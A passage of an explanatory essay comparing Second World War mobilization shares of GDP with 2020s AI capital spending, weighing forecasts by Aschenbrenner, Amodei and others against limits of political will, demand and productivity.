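# Whether an AI race could bring wartime levels of urgency and spending without a war

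## What wartime mobilization took and how far AI spending is from it

In a wartime mobilization, a nation redirects a large part of its output, labour and industry to one goal, usually through state command, taxes and borrowing. The standard examples come from the Second World War, when the United States put a little over 40 percent of its national output into the war at the peak, Britain about 55 percent, and the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan between 60 and 76 percent.

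In the 2020s a few American technology companies began to spend heavily on artificial intelligence (AI), above all on data centers, the chips that fill them and the equipment that powers them. This spending on long-lived assets, called capital expenditure or capex, roughly doubled in 2026, to between 2 and 3 percent of US output. People disagree about whether rivalry between these firms, rivalry between the United States and China, or decisions made by AI systems could push that figure to wartime levels without a shooting war. Part of the disagreement arises because they mean different things by "wartime".

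### Reading a share of GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that labour and property in a country produce in a year, according to *Shares of gross domestic product* from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which keeps the US national accounts. It is the sum of four kinds of spending. Consumption is what households buy. Private investment is what firms spend on buildings, equipment and software, plus new housing and changes in inventories. Government purchases include public salaries, weapons, roads and schools, but not pensions and other transfers, which count only when the recipients spend them. Net exports are exports minus imports, and imports are subtracted because the other three categories include things made abroad. In 1944, US consumption was $108.5 billion, private investment $7.8 billion, government purchases $105.5 billion and net exports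 minus $2.2 billion, according to the Census Bureau's *Gross Domestic Product in Current and Real (1996) Dollars*. Apart from rounding, these add up to the year's GDP of $219.7 billion.

A GDP share is a year's spending on some purpose divided by that year's GDP. It makes 1944 comparable with 2026 without working out what a dollar bought in each year. It doesn't show who paid, who gave the orders or whether anyone went without. The volume of spending can rise while its share falls if the economy grows faster, as happened with American consumption during the war. The spending can also include imports, which aren't part of the country's own output. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Virginia raises US investment and US imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to US GDP on arrival, but its full price is counted in "AI spending as a share of GDP".

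### The wartime shares

The columns below show US figures as percentages of GDP. The first is the defense line of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* divided by annual GDP from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product*, a copy of the Bureau's own series. The fiscal-year columns come from *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, a compilation of Treasury and budget-office data, and the last column comes from the Census Bureau figures.

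| Year | Defense purchases (calendar year) | Defense outlays (fiscal year) | Federal receipts (fiscal year) | Federal deficit (fiscal year) | Private investment (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1.8 | n/a | 7.1 | 3.2 | 10.1 |
| 1940 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 13.4 |
| 1941 | 11.9 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 14.3 |
| 1942 | 32.2 | 17.8 | 10.1 | 14.2 | 6.4 |
| 1943 | 42.7 | 37.0 | 13.3 | 30.3 | 3.1 |
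| 1944 | 43.3 | 37.8 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 3.6 |
| 1945 | 37.2 | 37.5 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 4.8 |

The two defense columns differ in the early years because federal fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1942 ended less than seven months after Pearl Harbor. The gap at the peak arises partly because the national accounts count the depreciation of existing military equipment as defense consumption and the budget does not; timing does not explain it. *Outlays by Superfunction and Function*, an older budget table, shows a peak of 39.2 percent because it uses an earlier, smaller estimate of national product. A fair summary of the peak is about 40 percent, give or take three points.

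Several other powers devoted a larger share of national income to the war than the United States did. According to *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998), military spending peaked at 42 percent of national income in the United States, 55 percent in Britain (in 1943), 61 percent in the Soviet Union (in 1942 and 1943) and 76 percent in Japan (in 1944). It reached 70 percent in Germany in 1943 and probably about three quarters in 1944, but never exceeded 23 percent in Italy. The German and Japanese peaks came just before economic collapse, so they are poor guides to what an economy can sustain. The Soviet Union sustained around 60 percent with Allied aid.

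These figures count some goods twice, because under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supply to its allies, both the sender and the receiver counted the same goods as their own war effort. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) removes the double counting and measures everything against net national product, a smaller total that excludes depreciation and indirect taxes. At its peak, Britain used war resources worth 57 percent of its national product but financed only 47 percent at home. The United States used 47 percent and supplied 54 percent. Germany used 76 percent and financed 60 percent, drawing the rest from the countries it had occupied. The United States therefore took a larger share out of its own economy than Britain did, contrary to the usual impression.

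### Where the American resources came from

Between 1939 and 1944, defense's share of American output rose by about 42 percentage points, so the other shares together fell by the same amount. Household consumption accounted for about 24 points of the fall, civilian government purchases for nearly 10, private investment for 6 or 7, and net exports for about 2.

Despite that arithmetic, American households consumed more in 1944 than in 1939, at least by the official measure. Census Bureau figures show a 16 percent rise in real consumption, meaning consumption adjusted for price changes. Consumption dipped by 2.4 percent in 1942 and then recovered, although rationing limited what people could buy.

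Economic growth explains how both facts can be true. Real GDP rose by 90 percent between 1939 and 1944. Excluding the military share, output was 5 to 10 percent larger in 1944 than in 1939, depending on whether the share is measured in current or constant prices, so growth over those five years more than covered the American war effort. But the economy had already recovered a good deal by 1941, and growth after that year fell a little short of covering the war effort, so civilian output shrank by 4 to 8 percent from 1941 to 1944.

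Much of that growth came from putting idle people and factories to work. In 1939 real private investment in the United States was still 15 percent below its 1929 level, and Harrison notes that in 1938 the country had far more unused capacity than the other powers. War production could use that capacity before it had to take workers and machines from civilian production. Germany had a similar advantage when it rearmed in the 1930s. But the Soviet economy was already overstretched by the late 1930s, and Harrison describes how faster rearmament there meant taking resources from the civilian sector, especially from households. The Soviet case is the more useful warning for any country that begins mobilizing near full employment.

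Idle capacity explains how the economy produced the goods, but the government still had to move purchasing power out of private hands to buy them. Federal receipts tripled as a share of GDP, from 6.8 percent in fiscal 1940 to 20.9 percent in fiscal 1944. The government borrowed the rest of the money, partly by selling war bonds to households. In fiscal 1943 the deficit was 30.3 percent of GDP, and receipts covered less than a third of federal outlays. A year later they covered nearly half. Federal debt held by the public rose from 42 percent of GDP in 1941 to 106 percent in 1945.

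Civilian investment took the sharpest cut, with real private investment falling 69 percent between 1941 and 1943. Firms and households put off building and replacing things, which an economy can do for a few years at most. The squeeze within the federal budget was even harsher. By fiscal 1945, defense made up 89.5 percent of outlays, while spending on education, health, income support and veterans had fallen from 4.3 percent of national product to 0.9 percent.

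### Four tests of "wartime level"

"Wartime" can refer to the share of a country's output spent on a goal, how fast that spending rises, the goal's priority over others, or command by the state. A country can meet one of these tests but not another, so it helps to consider them separately.

The American benchmark for wartime spending is 40 percent of GDP. Ukraine came close in 2024, when it spent 34 percent of its GDP on defense and the United States spent 3.4 percent, according to *Putting the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

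The speed of mobilization is best measured in percentage points of GDP. A growth rate would mislead, since a small budget can double without taking up much more of the economy. Harrison calculated the largest shift each power managed in two years: 31 or 32 points for the United States (1941 to 1943), 38 for Britain, 44 for the Soviet Union, 43 for Japan, 29 for Germany and 15 for Italy.

The priority test is about who has to yield when two users want the same steel, electricity or engineers. During the war, civilian users had to yield, as the fall in private investment shows. A rich buyer can also displace other users by outbidding them, with no official involved, and the effect on those users is much the same.

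Command concerns who makes economic decisions, and a state can take command while spending far less than 40 percent of GDP on its military. CSIS uses the term "wartime economy" only for a state that directly shapes production, labour and consumption. On a "wartime footing", by contrast, a government prepares for war mainly through contracts, subsidies and limited legal powers. CSIS analysts class Russia as a wartime economy because the state has converted civilian production lines, although its military spending is an estimated 7.1 percent of GDP (they think the true figure is higher).

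The American war effort, by contrast, took a very high share of national output with less government control than is commonly believed. According to Harrison, the huge rise in war production in the first year was almost entirely unregulated. By the middle of 1942, competing agencies had signed war contracts worth more than the whole gross national product of 1941, and a coherent system of controls took eighteen months to emerge. The federal government eventually controlled materials, wages, prices and consumer rations, but alone among the major Allies, it never directed industrial workers to particular jobs. Ten years after giving this account, Harrison compared all six powers and concluded that detailed controls had mattered less than the capacity to hold an economy together under extreme stress.

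### What AI spending amounts to

Most AI infrastructure spending comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of five of them (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) from company filings and forecasts.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
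|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of five firms, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP, % | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Share of US private fixed investment, % | 3.3 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 19.2 |

Total capex grew by 51 percent in 2024, by 69 percent in 2025 and, if the forecasts hold, by 98 percent in 2026. The 2026 figures come mostly from what the companies told investors. The 2027 figures are less certain because no firm had issued formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated them from signed contracts, lease commitments and capacity plans.

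The analyst firm TrendForce expected nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That is a rise of 60 percent, up from the 50 percent it had predicted earlier. Four of the nine companies are Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu), so the total should not be expressed as a share of US GDP. If the five American firms increased their spending by 60 percent from the Wachters' 2026 figure, they would spend about $1.2 trillion in 2027, or 3.7 percent of US GDP.

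Forecasters expect hyperscaler capex to rise as a share of GDP until 2027 and then level off. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), using figures from August 2026, puts the consensus forecast at roughly 3 percent of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029. That is a larger share than the telecom boom of the late 1990s reached, but the expected path does not resemble that of wartime spending from 1940 to 1943.

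These ratios are rough, and some of the errors offset each other. Comparing worldwide capex with American GDP makes the ratios too high, as does counting Amazon's warehouses and other spending that has little to do with AI. Wachter and Wachter also omit xAI and the smaller firms that rent out computing power, which lowers the ratios; together those companies spent about $38 billion in 2025. Companies also define capex differently. Microsoft, for instance, includes certain leases that others leave out.

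Epoch AI, a research group, counts only spending inside the United States by adding data-center construction, networking equipment and computer spending above its earlier trend. It assumes that 70 percent of networking spending is in the United States, which it considers consistent with where the hyperscalers spend. If the same share applied to all capex in 2026, the total would fall from 2.4 percent of GDP to about 1.7 percent. The economics newsletter Apricitas (2026) used a broader count and put US investment in data centers, computers and software at more than $1 trillion a year, around 3.5 percent of GDP. Three quarters of that is software of every kind, much of which firms would have written anyway.

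The capex share overstates how much American labour and industry AI has so far redirected, because the United States imports most of its data-center computers, chiefly from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. A tank built in Detroit used American labour and steel, whereas much of the physical work of producing imported servers is for now done abroad. Apricitas estimates that AI investment net of imports contributed only 0.3 percentage points to annualized GDP growth of 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

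Of the four tests, AI spending comes closest to meeting priority and fails share by a wide margin. Its speed is high for private investment but far below that of a war. By Slok's figures, it adds about 0.85 points of GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, close to twice the pace of the housing boom at its fastest, whereas the United States added more than 15 points a year between 1941 and 1943. On priority, AI accounts for nearly a seventh of private fixed investment in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that corporate equipment investment would have been negative without it. Apricitas reported that the price of computer memory had more than tripled in a year, so other buyers of electronics were already paying more because of the boom. Still, AI has displaced nothing on the scale of the 69 percent fall in private investment after 1941. AI spending also fails the test of command, because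 the companies set their own budgets and no government orders them to build.

### The size of the gap

Wachter and Wachter assume a US economy of about $31.5 trillion in 2026. Forty percent of that is $12.6 trillion, about 17 times the $755 billion that the five firms are spending. The multiple is at least ten under any reasonable definition of AI spending. It is about 24 counting only the estimated American portion of the firms' capex, and about 11 counting all data-center, computer and software investment.

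The time needed to close the gap depends on how fast capex grows. If it grows by a fraction g each year and GDP stays fixed, the number of years n solves 0.755 × (1 + g)ⁿ = 12.6. Closing the gap would take four years if capex doubled every year, as in 2026, six years at the 60 percent growth TrendForce forecasts for 2027, and nearly eight years at the 44 percent implied by the Wachters' 2027 estimate. If GDP grew by 3 percent a year in dollars, the first figure would rise by only about two months and the second by about five.

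If AI capex doubled every year from its 2026 level of 2.4 percent of GDP, it would reach 4.8, 9.6, 19 and then 38 percent in four years. American defense purchases grew faster than that in World War II, from 2.7 percent of GDP in 1940 to 42.7 percent three years later. But the later doublings would be harder than the first. The first would add about $750 billion in a year, which is ambitious but not far above current forecasts. The fourth would add $6 trillion, or 19 percent of GDP, in a year. The United States has made a jump of that size once, in 1942, when defense purchases rose from 11.9 to 32.2 percent of GDP.

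Private investment is also too small to fund spending on a wartime scale on its own. All US private fixed investment in 2026, including every house, factory, truck and software licence, comes to about $5.5 trillion, or 17 percent of GDP. Even if all of it went to AI, AI spending would be less than half of the wartime share of GDP. The rest would have to come from household consumption, government budgets, foreign savers or additional output.

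## The case that rivalry alone will be enough

Some people who expect very powerful AI also think the race to build it will mobilize whole economies without a war. They expect companies to spend more each year because AI is profitable, and governments to add public money once they fear that a rival country could win the race. The goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and then superintelligence, which would be far better than people at that work.

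Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known version of the argument in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) predicted "a long-unseen mobilization of American industrial might" worth trillions of dollars before 2030. The essay is unusually easy to check because it gives figures for particular years.

### How the argument works

AI models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computing power, or compute, to train them. Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Developers made further gains by letting models use abilities they already had, for instance by giving them tools or more time to think. He extended these trends to 2027 and got a 100,000-fold increase in four years. That was the size of the increase between GPT-2, which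 in 2019 could barely write a coherent story, and GPT-4, which wrote complicated programs. Staying on the trend, however, means buying a much larger cluster of chips every year.

A lead matters in this argument because AGI could do AI research. Aschenbrenner pictured hundreds of millions of AI systems compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* also develops this idea. A developer a few months ahead could soon be years ahead, and its country would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. A company or government that believes this has reason to spend far more than next year's sales would justify, since second place might be worth very little.

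Revenue pays for the early rounds of investment. Aschenbrenner thought that every tenfold increase in investment had so far paid for itself, and that AI could plausibly bring one large technology company $100 billion a year in revenue by mid-2026. For example, if a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 350 million paying users bought an AI add-on at $100 a month, Microsoft would collect about $140 billion a year. AI that could replace whole workers would earn far more, because white-collar wages worldwide come to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Aschenbrenner thought that if profits still fell short, national security concerns could lead the state to get involved.

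### The forecasts to 2030

Aschenbrenner made separate projections for the largest cluster used to train a single model and for all AI investment worldwide, which also pays for the chips that serve customers. He described both projections as rough calculations.

| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Power it needs, gigawatts | Total AI investment in the year | Power for all AI, % of US electricity output |
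|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | billions | 0.1 | $150 billion | 1–2 |
| 2026 | tens of billions | 1 | $500 billion | 5 |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 | $2 trillion | 20 |
| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 | $8 trillion | 100 |

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so the 2030 row would require a very large construction programme. Aschenbrenner judged it feasible in the United States with natural gas. About 1,200 new wells could supply a 100-gigawatt cluster, and the power plants would cost around $100 billion, a small part of the total. He blamed permitting rules and climate commitments for most of the difficulty. Chip production would need a larger expansion, because AI would use four times the 2024 output of the most advanced factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips.

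Aschenbrenner cited railways and wars as precedents for such sums. Private British railway investment between 1841 and 1850 added up to about 40 percent of a year's GDP. In the Second World War, Britain and Japan borrowed more than 100 percent of GDP and the United States more than 60 percent. Neither precedent shows a peacetime economy mobilizing at wartime levels. The borrowing was on that scale but happened during a war, and the railway investment averaged about 4 percent of GDP a year over the decade, only slightly above what the hyperscalers may spend in 2027.

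China is a better precedent in one respect, because it has invested more than 40 percent of its GDP for two decades without a war. Aschenbrenner suggested that AI investment could eventually exceed $10 trillion a year if AGI raised growth enough to make such investment rates normal. But China's total includes housing, roads and factories, whereas the United States spent a similar share of its GDP on the war alone in 1944.

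### What had happened by late 2026

Several of these forecasts can now be checked against good sources. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compares the essay with events up to May 2026. The most detailed account of compute is *Dylan Patel*, Dwarkesh Patel's August 2026 podcast interview with the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

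| Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $100–200 billion of AI investment in 2024 | Five US firms spent $226 billion on capex of all kinds | Wachter and Wachter |
| About $500 billion in 2026 | Four firms expect to spend $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| $1 trillion a year by 2027 | Not yet due, but the same four firms will probably spend about that much | Fitzgerald |
| A 1-gigawatt training cluster around 2026 | Anthropic used less than 0.2 gigawatts for the main training run of its Mythos model | Dylan Patel |
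| Power becomes the tightest constraint | Waiting times for large gas turbines reached six years | Dubach |
| A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due; by May 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not voted trillions | Dubach |

Aschenbrenner underestimated spending. Dylan Patel puts industry-wide capex at a little over $1 trillion in 2026, twice Aschenbrenner's forecast. The higher starting point makes the later figures in that forecast easier to reach, since investment would now have to grow by about 68 percent a year to hit $8 trillion in 2030. TrendForce forecasts growth of 60 percent in 2027, which is not far below that rate, but the analysts' consensus is that hyperscaler spending will level off as a share of GDP soon afterwards.

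The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald, but they still signalled higher spending for 2027. Companies in a race would behave this way, but strong demand could also explain it. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Fitzgerald, who counts references to superintelligence in the companies' results, found none in Amazon's or Google's. Amazon justified its plans by the growth of its cloud business.

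Revenue is harder to judge because the cloud companies' figures mix AI with ordinary computing. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled and revenue from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew by 48 percent. The evidence from the AI labs favours Aschenbrenner. Dylan Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt of compute that costs $10–15 million, which gives it a strong reason to buy more.

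Total compute has grown quickly, but no one has built a cluster as large as Aschenbrenner forecast because labs divide their compute among several uses. Anthropic, for example, had several gigawatts available but did not put them into one training run. Dylan Patel estimates that labs have used about half their compute for research experiments, 40 percent for serving customers and only 10 percent for developing the final model. Further growth in compute depends heavily on paying customers.

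The essay's political predictions have fared worst. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, which puts national laboratories to work on AI for science, and compared it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. But Dubach found none of the institutional changes that Aschenbrenner had expected to come with such language. The government also loosened controls on chip exports, which Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten.

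### Amodei's trillions

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a rough, purely commercial forecast in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute that year and that the figure would triple annually, to about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $1–1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3–4.5 trillion in 2029, or, in Amodei's words, "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029".

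Those prices are for a year's use of the compute, and buying it outright costs much more. Dylan Patel cites $40–50 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking alone. If the industry built 300 gigawatts in 2029, it would need $12–15 trillion up front, equal to 38 to 48 percent of US GDP in 2026. Amodei's build rate would imply spending on a wartime scale, though the total is worldwide and Amodei did not draw that conclusion. Patel expects the world to add only 90 to 100 gigawatts in 2029.

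Amodei also gave a reason for companies to limit their spending on compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year, to about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If the company assumed two more years of such growth, it would order $1 trillion of compute a year for the end of 2027. It would then go bankrupt if its revenue reached only $800 billion. Data centers take a year or two to build, and although Amodei was confident that AI would match a "country of geniuses" within a few years, he was much less sure how soon customers would pay for it.

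Dwarkesh Patel argued for racing. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year was much better than $300 billion, Patel answered that it was if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei granted some gain, but replied that a company whose timing was off by a year would destroy itself. The commercial version of the argument holds only if Patel is right about this, at least for companies with enough money to survive a mistake. Economists study the same choice in models of contests, where several competitors spend money but only one wins.

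In the long run, Amodei expects the size of the economy to cap spending. He said that AI might raise economic growth to between 10 and 20 percent a year, but that compute is tripling annually. He said compute could become most of what the economy produces, but he did not predict that it would or give a date.

### When governments join the race

In the geopolitical version of the argument, governments step in when companies run out of money, or when they decide that AGI is too important to leave to companies. In Aschenbrenner's account, the US government absorbs the leading labs by 2027 or 2028, whether or not the labs volunteer. Congress provides trillions of dollars for compute and power, and the core researchers move to a secure government facility.

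The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) from the bipartisan U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission soon proposed something similar, urging lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the top recommendation out of 32, according to the news site MeriTalk. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a DX rating, the highest priority in defense contracting, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

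The Commission did not propose a sum, and the comparison it chose does not imply a large one. Aschenbrenner notes that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP. In 2026 that would be about $126 billion, roughly a sixth of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are spending. The DX rating would bring AI closer to wartime treatment than the money would, because it would let AI projects get scarce equipment ahead of other buyers.

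The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* argues for a public-private build-up that leaves companies in charge of their own work. Its author, Benson Pham, contends that markets alone cannot clear the obstacles to AGI, such as waits of up to seven years to connect a data center to the grid. He proposes a National AGI Consortium with matched public and private funding and a board on which companies hold the majority. It would speed up permits, share compute and pay for early-stage research, but it could not develop AGI products.

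Pham models the consortium on the War Production Board of the Second World War, the defense research agency DARPA and SEMATECH, a semiconductor consortium. DARPA was created after the Soviet launch of Sputnik and SEMATECH after Japan's rise in chipmaking, so rivalry has moved the government to act in peacetime. But SEMATECH's budget was only $200 million a year. Of the three models, only the War Production Board involved mobilization on the scale at issue, and it operated during a world war.

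### How close the forecasts come to 40 percent

None of these writers and speakers forecasts that AI spending will reach 40 percent of US GDP. The table compares their figures with the 2026 US GDP of $31.5 trillion.

| Who | Year | Spending in the year | % of 2026 US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2027 | $1 trillion | 3 |
| Dylan Patel | 2028 | $3–4 trillion | 10–13 |
| Amodei | 2029 | $3–4.5 trillion | 10–14 |
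| Aschenbrenner | 2030 | $8 trillion | 25 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 2030 | close to $10 trillion | 32 |

These percentages are somewhat high because the spending is worldwide and the economy will be larger by the time it happens. If US GDP grew by 4.5 percent a year in dollars, the two figures for 2030 would fall to about 21 and 27 percent. Dwarkesh Patel called spending on that scale very plausible if compute kept growing, but conceded that people might not allow it.

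Neither the Commission nor Pham gives a share of GDP. Pham cites estimates of $5.2 trillion for AI data centers worldwide by 2030 and $1.4 trillion for energy. Spread over five years, that is about $1.3 trillion a year, or 4 percent of US GDP. The geopolitical version relies on a government that can tax, borrow and command, as governments did in the war, but its supporters have not said how much of the economy they expect the government to take. Supporters of the commercial version do give figures, and it has the better record, but even its boldest forecast falls short of 40 percent.

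### Where the argument could fail

Much depends on whether revenue keeps pace with spending. Amodei finds it hard to imagine that the industry won't have trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030, but companies have to order data centers before they know how much revenue they will have. Investment of $8 trillion a year would probably exceed the industry's revenue, so lenders and shareholders would have to share the companies' confidence in future revenue.

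The argument also holds only if a lead in AI is worth the price, and it won't be if rivals can copy it cheaply. Dubach points out that governments could control the uranium and plutonium for atomic bombs, whereas anyone who steals a trained model can copy it without limit. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model built on a fraction of the leading labs' budgets. Pham says Chinese models have cut the American lead from years to months and treats this as a reason to hurry, but a shorter lead could equally persuade a company that being first isn't worth risking bankruptcy. Aschenbrenner would answer that a few months are enough if AI has begun to automate AI research. A short lead can justify spending trillions only if that is true, or at least widely believed.

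The weakest premise is that fear of a rival would move a government to spend on a wartime scale before anyone attacked. Private investment is too small for that, so the state would have to provide the rest of the money unless AI first made the economy much larger. Aschenbrenner's examples of states raising money on that scale all come from the two world wars.

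## The case that without a war, money and consent set the limit

Other people doubt that an AI race could mobilize a whole economy in peacetime. In their view, a state can raise taxes steeply, command factories and ration goods only during a war or under a threat that feels like war to the public. Without those powers, AI spending depends on companies, which stop investing once they no longer expect to earn the money back from customers. Defense analysts and historians make the political argument and economists make the economic one, but nobody has set out the whole case in one place.

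### What a government needs in order to mobilize

*What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Todd Harrison, 2026) lists four foundations of mobilization: economic strength, workforce capacity, industrial capacity and political will. A shortage of any one can hold back the rest. The list is meant for armies and weapons, but it applies fairly well to data centers. Harrison, who studies defense budgets at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, is not the economic historian Mark Harrison.

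The United States borrowed heavily for every major war it fought, and its public finances are in much worse shape now than in 1940. Still, an AI race can draw on an economy far larger than it was then, and technology companies have raised their investment without any new tax.

An AI race needs electricians and chip engineers instead of soldiers, and without conscription employers can recruit them only by paying more. The AI industry may find it easier than the arms industry to expand industrial capacity. Todd Harrison expects the bottlenecks in a modern mobilization to be specialized suppliers, scarce skills and critical materials, which take years of peacetime investment to expand. AI companies are already making some of that investment.

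Political will is the foundation the race most clearly lacks. According to Todd Harrison, people will accept steep sacrifices to counter a threat they see as existential, but may resist even modest ones when countering the threat seems optional. A rival's lead in AI is hard to see, so leaders would have to ask for sacrifices based on forecasts. They would also be asking on behalf of some of the world's richest companies, and Americans have accused suppliers of profiteering in nearly every war.

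The spending record fits this account. By Todd Harrison's count, US defense spending has passed 10 percent of GDP only four times. It reached 13 percent in the Civil War, 16 percent in the First World War, 43 percent in the Second World War and 14 percent in the Korean War. Excluding a distorted figure for Kuwait, the highest modern shares elsewhere are 37 percent in Ukraine in 2023, 34 percent in Eritrea in 1999 and 30 percent in Israel in 1975. All three countries were at war or had recently fought one.

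Supporters of the race argument can reply that the condition is a perceived threat, which doesn't have to be a war. Their best evidence is 1941, when the United States spent 11.9 percent of GDP on defense although it was at war for less than four weeks of the year. Still, Germany had already conquered France, and Americans could follow the fighting in the newspapers. Rivalry with China is less vivid, but it does influence policy in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on an "open secret" there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", though nobody has yet tried this with a steep tax rise.

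### Why the Manhattan Project is a poor guide

People who want a national AI project often compare it to building the atomic bomb. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how the Army built and guarded the secret cities where the scientists worked, and proposes a similar role for the Army now.

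Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who is in command, what safety means in each field, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She points out that only the president can order a US nuclear launch, whereas the heads of private companies decide when to release an AI model, and any harm comes later, when other people misuse it. She still finds the analogy useful as a warning against giving single individuals so much responsibility. She concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is nearly the opposite of a crash programme.

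The historian Adam Tooze, in *Against historic normalization* (October 2026), objects to the comparison because private greed and risky debt drive the AI race. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) says that AI, unlike building a bomb or landing on the moon, is not a discrete project with a clear endpoint. That makes it harder to ask people for sacrifices, because nobody can tell them when they will end.

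Even if an AI race matched the Manhattan Project perfectly, that would be little evidence for or against spending reaching 40 percent of GDP, because the project peaked at 0.4 percent. Private ownership doesn't rule out mobilization, since private companies built most American weapons in the Second World War under government contracts. If stopping the AI boom would crash the stock market, politicians have a strong reason to keep it going.

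### Demand as the limit on company spending

A company has a financial reason to build another data center if it expects to earn more than the cost of capital, which is the return its lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere at similar risk. Its earnings also have to cover the lost value of AI equipment, which becomes obsolete quickly. If the equipment loses 20 percent of its value each year and investors want a 10 percent return, every $100 of equipment has to earn $30 a year after running costs.

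If capex stays at a constant share of an economy growing by 5 percent a year in dollars, the stock of equipment settles at four times annual capex and has to earn 1.2 times annual capex each year. With capex at the five big firms' 2026 level of 2.4 percent of GDP, the equipment would have to earn 2.9 percent of GDP, or about $900 billion a year. With capex at 40 percent of GDP, it would have to earn 48 percent of GDP, more than the roughly 40 percent that all capital in the United States earns now. A short burst would be easier to repay. After a single year at 40 percent, the new equipment would have to earn 12 percent of GDP a year.

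Goldman Sachs put the present value of the extra capital revenue AI could generate in the United States at $8 trillion, within a range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, according to investingLive's *Goldman see AI investmnt sustainable, future productivity gains far outweigh current capex* (2025). One year of spending at the wartime share would cost $12.6 trillion, which is well above Goldman's central estimate and slightly above the middle of its range, although sales abroad would add to the returns.

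The other side can answer that expectations drive investment, and that AI companies' expectations are evidently very high. Wachter and Wachter calculated what the companies would have to believe for their capital spending to be rational. As Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* explains, the companies must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by about 170 percent. In the moderate scenario, the sector grows from 3 percent of GDP to 8 percent by 2030, and in the most extreme scenario it grows to 39 percent. But Windfall Trust adds that the 170 percent figure is too high if companies are overbuilding to keep rivals out. A company that fears losing its existing business may spend more than the new market alone could repay.

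### How much AI could add to productivity

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. It concerns total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average saving. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the four inputs:

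- Tasks exposed to AI make up 20 percent of GDP.
- Companies can profitably automate 23 percent of those tasks.
- AI cuts labour costs in them by 27 percent on average.
- Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the value added.

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years. He lowers this to less than 0.53 percent because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. The often-quoted "0.7" comes from the paper's first version, in April 2024, which put the gain at 0.71 percent.

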